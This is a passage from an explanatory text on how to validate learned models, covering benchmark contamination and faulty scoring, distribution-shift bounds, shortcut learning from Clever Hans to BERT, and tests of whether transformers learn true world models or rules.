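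Keeping the questions secret prevents most direct copying, but repeated scoring can still reveal information about them. By 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest for solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same private set of 100 tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). If 10,000 independent entries each had a true accuracy of 50 per cent, the best would score about 69 per cent on 100 tasks by chance. Real entries resemble one another, so chance probably raised the best score by less than this. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions or the scoring.

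### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has had both leaked problems and faulty scoring. In each task, a model must fix a bug in an open-source software project, and automated tests check the fix. The projects' code and past fixes are public. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

The audit found signs that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), flawed automatic tests rejected correct solutions.

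That percentage doesn't describe the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems for their high failure rate. Models are likely to fail often on a problem whose tests reject correct solutions, so such problems will be more common in the sample than in the full set. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 problems have flawed tests, and models often fail on 80 of these and on 60 of the 400 sound ones. An audit of those 140 difficult problems would find flaws in 57 per cent, although only 20 per cent of the benchmark is flawed. In SWE-bench Verified, the 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500. That is a minimum, since the remaining 362 problems may also have flaws. For example, some of their tests might accept wrong solutions, and an audit of frequent failures is unlikely to find those.

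Having seen a problem raises a model's score, while a test that rejects correct solutions lowers it, so the audit doesn't show whether the published scores are too high or too low overall. The defects can also combine. If a test accepts only one form of the repair, a model that remembers the original correction may pass where a more capable model fails. Xu and colleagues' adjustment doesn't address these defects, because it deals only with luck in the choice of tasks. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the scores more precise but wouldn't remove the defects.

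## What does a test say about cases unlike those tested?

A score depends on the kinds of cases in the test. On random strings, the rival's accuracy falls as the strings get longer, although neither the rival nor the target changes. Longer strings have more places where *aab* can occur, so the rival's one mistake comes up more often.

| Length | Rival is right | A rule that accepts everything is right |
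|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| 7 | 42.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 22.7% | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 99.0% |

Even the ranking of two rules may change on cases unlike those tested. A validator who tested both rules in the table on strings of length 3 would choose the rival, which is the worse of the two from length 5 onwards.

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a learner is tested on and the one it is used on. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) points out that Hoeffding's bound does not hold across such a shift. A larger test at length 3 would only measure the 87.5 per cent more precisely. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) that theory offers no guarantees for such cases in general. Any guarantee needs an assumption about how the two distributions are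 related.

### What can change

In the table, the inputs change but the rule that gives the correct answers stays the same, which is called covariate shift. If the old test contains some cases of the new kind, a validator can give them more weight. Suppose a test has 990 strings of length 3 and ten of length 10, but 90 per cent of the strings in use will have length 10. The ten long strings should count for 90 per cent of the score. If the rival gets two of them right, the exact interval for its accuracy on long strings runs from 2.5 to 55.6 per cent, so the estimate is very rough. Reweighting can't be used if the test has no long strings.

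The correct rule can also change while the inputs stay the same. A spam filter's user may change jobs and start to want messages she used to mark as spam. If the rival became the correct rule, a learned rule that matched the old target would fall from 100 to 87.5 per cent accuracy on strings of length 3, and no one could detect the drop from the strings alone.

The easiest change to correct for is a change only in how often each answer occurs, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. At length 3, the rival correctly rejects both strings it should reject but wrongly rejects one of the six it should accept. If a share *r* of the strings should be rejected, its error rate is (1 − *r*)/6. A validator who knows that *r* has risen from 25 to 70 per cent can calculate, without a new test, that the error rate has fallen from 12.5 to 5 per cent.

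All three changes can happen together. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program may have different scanners, sicker patients and doctors who use a different threshold for calling someone ill. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) cites several studies in which programs for detecting diseases such as skin cancer and pneumonia generalised poorly, often because of distribution shift.

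### A bound on the new error rate

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study learners that have many labelled cases from an old setting and few or none from the new one. Their bound applies to any rule *h* in a class H of candidates:

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + d + λ.

- e_old(h) and e_new(h) are the rule's error rates in the two settings.
- d is a distance between the two sets of inputs. For any two rules in H, compare how often they disagree in the old setting with how often they disagree in the new one. The largest difference for any pair is d. (The original definition is twice this number, and the bound then uses half of it.)
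- λ is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof is short. Let *g* be the rule that achieves λ.

1. If *h* is wrong on a new case, then either *g* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So e_new(h) is at most e_new(g) plus the share of new cases on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of d, that share is at most d more than the share of old cases on which they disagree.
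3. If they disagree on an old case, one of them is wrong. So the old share is at most e_old(h) + e_old(g).
4. Adding these up gives e_old(h) + d + e_old(g) + e_new(g), and the last two terms make λ.

Suppose H contains only the target and the rival, and the strings change from length 3 to length 10. The target is always right, so λ is zero and the rival is wrong whenever the two rules disagree. They disagree on 12.5 per cent of the old strings and 77.3 per cent of the new ones, so d is 64.8 points. The bound on the rival's new error rate is 12.5 + 64.8 + 0 = 77.3 per cent, which equals its actual rate.

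The bound becomes useless if H contains all containment decision lists. One such list rejects every string that contains any of the 16 strings of length 4 and accepts everything else. It agrees with "accept everything" on all strings of length 3 and disagrees on all strings of length 10. This makes d 100 per cent, even though the rule being tested hasn't changed.

### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

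A validator can estimate e_old(h) from labelled old cases and d from unlabelled cases in both settings, although Klivans and colleagues say that all known algorithms for computing such distances take exponential time even for basic classes. The validator cannot estimate λ from the same data, because λ depends on the correct answers in the new setting. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls λ the non-estimable term, and *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) says that people typically assume it is small.

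Klivans and colleagues give a simple argument that this assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. In one world the new answers follow the old rule, so λ is zero. In another, every new answer is reversed, so any rule that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, and λ is one. The labelled old cases and the unlabelled new cases are the same in both worlds, so a procedure that certifies the old rule in the first will also certify it in the second, where it is always wrong. Klivans and colleagues call this example contrived. Few people would expect every answer to reverse, but their reasons come from knowing something about the new setting or from labelling some cases there.

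Many adaptation methods transform the inputs until old and new ones look alike, which makes d small. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample showing that a small d and a small old error do not guarantee a small new error. In a similar case, the old inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, accepted above 0.5, and the new ones are numbers between 2 and 3, accepted below 2.5. Subtracting 2 from the new numbers makes the two sets look identical, but the old rule is then wrong on every new case. Before the subtraction, a rule that accepts everything between 0.5 and 2.5 would have been right in both settings, so the transformation raised λ from zero to one. Something similar can happen in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that λ was much higher for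 features learned with one popular alignment method than for those of an ordinary pre-trained network.

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine which assumptions would be enough for a learner to succeed on new cases when it has no labels for them. They consider a small distance between the training inputs and the new ones, a candidate rule with low error on both, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the correct rule stays the same. Covariate shift is not enough, even when combined with either of the other two assumptions.

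The strings are an example of what can happen when the distance is not small. If the old cases all have length 2 or less, they provide no basis for choosing between the target and the rival, and the wrong choice will usually fail on new cases of length 10.

The other failure can occur even when d is small. Suppose the old cases are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000 and the new cases are the even ones. Each candidate rule accepts every number at or above some threshold. Any two thresholds have almost the same share of the odd numbers between them as of the even numbers, so d is only 0.2 per cent. Let the correct rule accept odd numbers above 500 and even numbers up to 500. This rule does not change between the old and new cases, but a learner that finds the perfect threshold for the odd numbers will be wrong on every even one.

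Stronger assumptions can make it possible to adapt a learner to a new setting, but adaptation may still require many cases. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled cases from the new setting, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

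### Tests made from whatever data exist

The simplest solution is to label a random sample of new cases. In *No Free Delivery Service*, Nickel (2024) studies what he calls passive data collection, in which developers instead use whatever data a social system produces. Popular films, for example, get most of the ratings, and a few users give a large share of them, but a recommender may have to predict any user's opinion of any film.

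Nickel defines test validity by considering every possible world that fits both the data and the validator's assumptions. Let θ be any estimate of a rule's error computed from the test data, and L its true error on the cases that matter. The setting is test-valid if, for at least one rule,

P(|θ − L| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the possible worlds. It follows that L must be at most θ + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If no rule meets this condition, no way of calculating a score from these data is valid, including methods that reweight cases to correct for biased sampling.

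He then assumes that the full table of users' opinions has a limited rank, which is roughly the number of separate tastes needed to explain it. Suppose each film has an action score and a romance score, and each user has a weight for each. If a user gives a rating of 5 to a film that scores 1 on both, that rating alone doesn't determine her weights, which could be 4 for action and 1 for romance, or the reverse. For a film that scores 1 on action and 0 on romance, the first pair of weights predicts a rating of 4 and the second a rating of 1.

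In general, a world of rank *k* requires every user to have rated at least *k* films, each with at least *k* ratings from other users who meet the same condition. Graph theorists call the part of the data where this holds the *k*-core. Nickel proves that if some users or films are outside it, the whole setting is test-invalid. His figures, matched to a well-known set of book ratings, show how quickly the core can shrink as *k* rises. All users have enough ratings for rank 8, but only 11.3 per cent do for rank 20, and 0.2 per cent for rank 100.

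He also fitted 100 tables of rank 50 to the MovieLens 100k film ratings. All of them reproduced the known ratings almost perfectly, but on the unknown ratings the median difference between two tables was 23 to 49 per cent of the full range, depending on the pair. The problem affects some users more than others. At rank 60, the condition would hold for 67 per cent of the users listed as technicians and 14 per cent of those listed as homemakers.

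Collecting more data in the same way helps very slowly, because most new ratings go to items that already have many. In one of Nickel's examples, with ten million items, reaching a randomly chosen item would take at least 2 × 10²¹ samples on average. He recommends collecting the particular ratings that would enlarge the core, and inviting the people concerned to contribute data. The same analysis applies to tests of factual question answering if the aim is to cover all possible facts and the data mainly cover facts that people write about.

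The theorem gives a probability of exactly zero that an estimate will be accurate, partly because it treats all the worlds that fit the data as equally likely and puts no limits on the unknown values. Predicted ratings on a five-point scale can't be arbitrarily far off, and a service that mostly recommends popular films doesn't need to be right about every pair of user and film. Nickel accepts that valid conclusions are possible about cases like those collected and about users well inside the core. The MovieLens experiment supports the more modest claim that a good score on the known ratings doesn't rule out large errors on the others.

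### Testing the assumptions

If a guarantee depends on an assumption about the inputs, a validator can try to test the assumption. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) studies this for cases where some labels may be wrong. A learner is then guaranteed only to come within ε of the best rule in its class, and for fast learners this guarantee often holds only if the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction).

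A held-out test cannot check a guarantee that the learned rule's error rate is within ε of the best in its class. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the learned rule is wrong on 25 per cent of fresh cases. The guarantee held if the best rule in the class is also wrong on at least 24 per cent. But a nearly perfect rule may exist that the learner missed because the inputs were not Gaussian, as the guarantee assumes.

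Rubinfeld and Vasilyan therefore pair the learner with a tester. The tester must usually accept if the assumption is true, and it must be unlikely that the tester accepts but the learner's guarantee fails. The tester checks only the properties that the learner needs, because no finite sample can establish that inputs are exactly or even nearly Gaussian in the usual strict sense. For halfspaces, which accept the points on one side of a flat boundary, it compares averages such as those of x₁² and x₁x₂ with their Gaussian values of 1 and 0, and does the same for longer products.

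Klivans and colleagues extended this idea to distribution shift. Their procedure takes labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones, and returns either a rule or no rule. In the string example, suppose the only candidates are the target and the rival, and the old cases are the seven strings of length 2 or less. Both candidates fit these cases, so the procedure counts how many new strings contain *aab*. If the new strings are random strings of length 10, it returns no rule. If they are long strings in which *a* never occurs twice in a row, it can confidently return either rule, since none of them contains *aab*, even though they are very different from the old strings.

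One of their theorems concerns halfspaces with *n* coordinates and old inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. It assumes that a single halfspace gives the correct answer in both settings, so λ is zero, but makes no assumption about the new inputs. For a constant C, a procedure that receives C × n^(C log(1/ε)) cases from each setting has two properties, each with a failure probability of at most 1 per cent:

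- If it accepts, the rule it returns has an error rate of at most ε in the new setting.
- If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, it accepts.

The procedure uses the old cases to locate the boundary and checks that few new cases fall in the area where the boundary could still lie. This fails if nearly all the old cases have the same answer, because they give little information about where the boundary is. When that happens, the procedure compares averages, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan do, to make sure that nearly all the new cases have that answer too.

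The guarantee requires many cases. Even if C were 1, which is optimistic, 100 coordinates would require about 40,000 cases from each setting for an error rate of 10 per cent and 1.6 billion for 1 per cent. The procedure may also reject a rule that would have worked, since the theorem guarantees acceptance only when nothing has changed. Some other classes of rules require far more cases. A monotone rule on *n* yes-or-no inputs never switches from accept to reject when an input changes from no to yes. For large *n*, any such procedure for monotone rules needs at least 2^(0.04*n*) cases from one of the two settings, which is about a trillion for 1,000 inputs, if 1,000 is large enough for the theorem to apply. Learning these rules without a shift takes time that grows roughly like 2^√*n*.

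### Does accuracy on familiar cases predict the rest?

Most developers have no such guarantee and rely on experience. In many image tests, plotting models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on old data gives points close to a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". The rebuilt image tests described earlier followed it. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains that the line, once known, can be used to predict a model's accuracy on the new data. But finding the line requires testing at least a few models on labelled new cases.

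Scores on old and new cases can also fall on a line when no model has learned anything. Suppose every model either accepts everything or rejects everything, and "accept" is correct for 70 per cent of the old cases and 60 per cent of the new ones. Models that accept everything score 70 per cent on the old cases and 60 per cent on the new, while those that reject everything score 30 and 40 per cent, so a line fits the scores perfectly. Results on two tests of unfamiliar data can also be correlated just because some models are better at everything. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) deals with this for language models by removing the part of each result that performance on familiar data predicts and correlating what is left.

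Some developers try to detect unfamiliar inputs instead, so that the system can warn its user. Higher accuracy does not reliably bring better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers. Up to an accuracy of 76 per cent, that of a standard model, more accurate models tended to be better at detecting unfamiliar images, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08). A familiar-looking input does not guarantee a correct answer either. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), 50 versions of a model classified radar images. The share of images that counted as familiar for a version was significantly correlated with its accuracy on only one of the data sets, where the correlation was still only about 0.3.

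Other methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabelled new cases, for instance from how often two models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on data in which some feature is strongly but misleadingly correlated with the answer. It also tested five of the methods on groups without such strong correlations. They did not fail there, and the average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was between 0.64 and 0.79. Agreement between models indicates accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Two copies of the rival, for example, agree on every string of length 10 but are wrong on 77 per cent of them.

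## Has the learner found the rule, or something that only scores like it?

In the early 1900s, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that appeared to do arithmetic. When asked for the sum of two numbers, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trick. Hans could also answer strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals from his owner.

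The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, changing one circumstance at a time, such as whether the questioner knew the answer or whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was usually right if he could see someone who knew the answer, and seldom right otherwise. Pfungst found that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking and straightened a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw them straighten.

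More sums would not have exposed this, because each would have come with the same cue. Hans was using a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the test for reasons that fail elsewhere. Pfungst's method of varying the suspected cue while holding the rest fixed is still a good way to detect a shortcut. A validator who suspects that a learned rule rejects every string with *aa* can keep those two letters and vary the next one. The target rejects *aaa* and accepts *aab*, while the suspected rule rejects both.

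### Equal scores, different rules

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test of this kind for language models. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually follows from it, so a model can score well just by comparing words. HANS includes pairs where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

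In a follow-up, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the same data. The copies differed only in some random starting values and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test they all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On sentences with the subject and object swapped, like the one about the doctor, they scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Many rules can do equally well on the training data and the ordinary test, and small chance differences in training decide which one the learner returns. They found models in image recognition, medicine and language processing that scored almost the same on ordinary tests but performed differently on "stress tests", such as distorted pictures or photographs from another type of camera.

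These results are from models of about 2018 to 2020, so they aren't evidence of how today's models would do on the same sentences or pictures. But a test of any model still has to include cases where the possible rules give different answers.

### Directions through Manhattan

A validator who knows the true rule can look for such cases systematically. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this for transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan between pickup and drop-off points from taxi records. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". They then tested whether the transformers, which never saw a map, had in effect learned one.

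The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Because the map is finite, a finite-state machine can describe which routes are legal. Each state combines the current intersection with the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

The transformers scored very well on the usual checks. The next turn they rated most likely was legal nearly 100 per cent of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places. A simple formula applied to the transformers' internal values also identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

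But a high share of legal moves can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. A program that was exactly right about every next move would have the rules of the game, but one that is nearly always right may have learned nothing about the board.

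They therefore used two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression** takes two routes that lead to the same state. How the taxi got there should not affect where it can go next, so the transformer should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction** takes routes that lead to two different states. Some continuations are legal from one state and not from the other, like the endings that separate states in the W-method. Recall is the share of these that the transformer gets right, and precision is the share of the differences it makes that are real.

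In the string example, the rival fails distinction because it treats *aa* and *aab* alike, rejecting both whatever follows. The memoriser that accepts new strings fails compression because it rejects *aa* and accepts *aaa*, although the target treats them alike whatever follows.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
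| Shortest routes | 100% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 100% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random routes | 100% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each transformer's routes. The drawing program used real streets wherever it could, but it still had to add streets that pointed the wrong way or passed over others. As a control, they took correct routes and inserted errors at the same rate as the transformer trained on random routes made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors by a model with a correct map don't explain the result.

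As a practical test, the program sometimes forced a detour by replacing the transformer's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. With 1 per cent of turns replaced, the transformer trained on shortest routes completed 69 per cent of its trips legally, down from 99 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it completed 8 per cent.

There are two reasons to read the scores in the table with caution. First, the compression test is all or nothing for each pair of routes. A transformer "allows" a turn if it gives the turn a probability above 1 per cent, so a pair can fail because one turn gets 1.1 per cent after one route and 0.9 per cent after the other. Vafa and colleagues tried other thresholds, but any threshold has this effect to some degree. Second, the training data for the shortest-route transformers contained no pointless turns, so it gave them little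 evidence that such turns were possible.

That explanation doesn't apply to the transformer trained on random routes, which still failed half of the compression tests. Yet it completed 97 per cent of its trips when half of all turns were replaced, so a transformer with an incoherent map could still handle this kind of detour well. The two transformers that did badly on distinction as well as compression failed almost at once.

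Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games and one trained on artificial games looked similar on the usual checks, but only the one trained on artificial games did well on the new tests or could cope with unexpected moves. They also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, now several generations old, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 21 per cent on compression, because it often judged further statements differently after two sets of clues that meant the same thing. The method applies only where a finite-state machine describes the domain and the validator has that machine.

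### Planets and forces

A model may also have a useful rule that it fails to apply to new problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied this with planetary orbits. Kepler could predict orbits very accurately by treating them as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that Kepler's method could not solve. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had made the same step from Kepler's method to Newton's law.

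They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of the variation. They then tested what it would do with a new task:

1. Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Call these the state.
2. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and give the transformer 100 examples of it.
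3. Train the transformer a little further on these examples, and let it predict the quantity for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different quantities, starting from the original transformer each time.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, and orbits in different states different ones.

The test measures how the transformer tends to generalise from the examples, which is its bias in Mitchell's sense, so no single prediction has to be right. The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

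Next the researchers trained the transformer to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. A program then searched for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance at all. As a control, the program was also given predictions from a simple method that estimated the force from the most similar known states, and it found the correct law in all five samples.

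The control had an advantage because it received the masses, while the transformer received only positions. The force depends on a planet's mass, but a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the transformer couldn't infer the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the transformer two known forces from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies of comparable mass, and the best formula was again wrong. Missing information therefore probably doesn't explain all of the failure.

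A small additional test used three general-purpose language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced these three, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

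A model trained to predict the next move in Othello seems instead to have kept roughly as much of the board as that task required. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to draw the board after a series of moves, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the right set of legal moves.

### Was the test fair to the orbit model?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure with orbits to particular design choices. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. After training, a linear formula could recover the coordinates only roughly from the model's internal codes for the symbols, explaining 86 per cent of the variation. A model that represents positions with this much distortion can hardly calculate distances.

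Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use. With 100 positions, the dimensions of the ellipse could be read from its internal values almost exactly (99.8 per cent of the variation), and the force less accurately (about 90 per cent). With only two positions, the force could be read almost exactly (99.9 per cent), and the dimensions of the ellipse less accurately.

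A transformer that fails a test for Newton's law may have found Kepler's ellipses instead. The version with 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points.

The result with two positions is less surprising than it sounds, because any accurate predictor that sees only two positions must calculate something like the force. Two positions are enough to continue in a straight line, and the correction needed to get the true next position is roughly proportional to the force. Liu and colleagues also looked for quantities inside the transformer, while Vafa and colleagues tested how it handled new tasks. This difference matters because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, many quantities can be read from a network's internal values without the network using them. Liu and colleagues show that a learner's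 design strongly affects which rule it finds. They do not show that their two-position transformer would pass the earlier test, and they describe its better performance in unfamiliar situations as speculation.

### Asking for the rule

Another approach is to ask the learner to state its rule. Beger and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, did this with ARC-style visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers asked for both the finished grid and the rule in words, and judged them separately.

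When the models received the grids as text, some produced as many correct grids as people did. But their stated rules relied on surface features more often than people's rules did, and captured the intended idea less often. When the models received pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated a suitable rule and then failed to apply it. Judging by accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the rules with text and may have underestimated it with pictures. Checking stated rules is also an imperfect test, because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

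The benchmark *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) avoids this problem by testing the stated rule itself. Each of its 600 tasks starts with a rule that normally holds but has exceptions. In everyday terms, the rule might be that anyone who works with a manager has a key. The model is given several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, with all or most of the facts about them, and must write one logical formula that defines the exceptions, such as "anyone who shares an office". The formula is valid if the original rule, with these exceptions, holds in every world shown, which a program can check exactly.

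A formula that made everyone an exception would always be valid, so Batzoglou also counts the exceptions and compares them with the smallest possible number. He then tries each formula on five fresh worlds. Here are three of the eleven models he tested between January and March 2026:

| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Extra exceptions per world | Average formula size | Valid on the fresh worlds |
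|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest number of exceptions, but it used very long formulas. Of its formulas that were valid on the worlds shown, only 28.5 per cent also held in all five fresh worlds. If every formula had the same independent chance of holding in each fresh world, that chance would be about 78 per cent.

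A long formula can handle the worlds shown almost case by case, much as a containment decision list can fit any set of strings by listing them. In the version of the task where all the facts are known, every valid GPT-5.4 formula of fewer than 15 symbols also held on fresh worlds, compared with 15 per cent of those with 30 or more. This may be partly because short formulas are more common on easy tasks. The instructions may also have contributed, since they ranked having few exceptions above having a simple formula, although they did mention that the evaluation would include fresh worlds.

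When preparing a task, a program generates simple wrong or wasteful formulas, including some that earlier models had proposed, and adds worlds to the ones shown until every one of these formulas fails. The fresh worlds come from the same generator without this last step, so they are not a random part of the same set, as they would be in an ordinary held-out test. The worlds shown are deliberately harder, and a weak model can do better on the fresh ones. GPT-4o's formulas were valid on the worlds shown in 9 per cent of the fully observed tasks and on the fresh worlds in 17 per cent. This makes GPT-5.4's drop more telling, because harder fresh worlds can't easily explain it. But the gap between the two scores does not estimate the gap between training error and true error, because the two sets of worlds have different distributions.

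The benchmark also does not test whether a model has found the one true formula. Each task's author built it from a formula, but other valid formulas may need fewer exceptions. On tasks where no facts were missing, or where a formula only had to work under some way of filling in the missing facts, 56.8 per cent of GPT-5.4's valid answers needed fewer exceptions than the author's formula. Those answers averaged about 90 symbols, so many of them probably needed fewer exceptions because they fitted details of the worlds shown.

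### Looking inside

These tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try. A validator who can work out how a network produces its answers may be able to prove something about every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for the very simple task of finding the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, which were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

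A transformer gives each item in its input a weight, called attention, and uses these weights to combine the items. In these transformers, a number's weight depended almost entirely on its size, and increased by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up. A second part then copied the number with the most weight to the output.

This explanation also suggests where errors are likely. If the input is 37, 37, 37 and 38, the 38 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 37, which is only about 53 per cent of the total. If the other three numbers are each five lower than the largest, the largest gets more than 99 per cent. A validator who knew this would test sequences of nearly equal numbers first.

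Each transformer has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so Gross and colleagues could run it on all of them. This proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation, and each additional number in the sequence multiplies the work by 64. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can assume the worst order instead of checking every order. It can also reduce the problem to sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

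| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the main parts separately | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

All these guarantees are correct, but the shorter proofs give weaker ones. Where the explanation leaves something out, the proof must assume the missing part does the most damage possible. Small errors in different parts rarely all push in the same direction, but the proof cannot rely on that, so it has to add up the worst cases. With cruder bounds on the errors, proofs of about the same length as the last one guaranteed 35 per cent or practically nothing.

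If only the accuracy matters, a held-out test is easier because it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The proof gives certainty rather than statistical confidence, but only for the stated distribution. It also tests the explanation, because a mistaken account of the mechanism makes the proof rely more on worst-case assumptions, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this second purpose, to compare explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

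Progress towards larger models has been slow, and no one has come close to proving a useful guarantee of this kind for a modern language model. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later work applied the method to transformers that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and related operations from group theory. People wrote all of these proofs by hand, which the paper identifies as the main obstacle to proofs about larger models. It explores using a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the model's internal activity in terms of features shared across layers, but leaves a formal proof built on such a description to future work.

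### Does the learner need the true rule?

A user might reasonably ask why it matters whether the learner found the rule if its predictions are good. Kepler's ellipses are useful without a theory of gravity, and Liu and colleagues' best predictor was the one that fitted ellipses. Ilievski and colleagues argue that when people and AI systems work together, it is generally enough for the system's generalisations to agree with human concepts, even if it reaches them by a different process.

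This is right as long as the rules agree on every case that will come up. Two rules that agree on all possible inputs are the same rule for a user, even if they work differently inside. For a single planet going around a star, the ellipse and the law of gravitation make the same predictions. Their predictions differ when a second planet pulls on the first or a spacecraft fires its engine. Someone who only wants to know where an undisturbed planet will be next month can use either.

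Similarly, the transformer trained on shortest taxi routes would do well in a city where drivers always followed its directions and no street ever closed. With even a few wrong turns it became unreliable, and its score on undisturbed trips did not reveal this. A planner who wanted to learn the street layout from it would have been misled even without any disturbances, because that use requires the map itself to be correct.

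Whether a shortcut is acceptable therefore depends on whether the cases where it fails can occur, and on how much harm an error would do. A validator who can think of such a case should test it directly, as Pfungst did. Even when no such case comes to mind, a good score justifies less confidence than it seems to, because the 100 copies of BERT also looked interchangeable until someone thought of swapping the doctor and the lawyer.

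## Can checking cost less than learning, and can a weaker judge do it?

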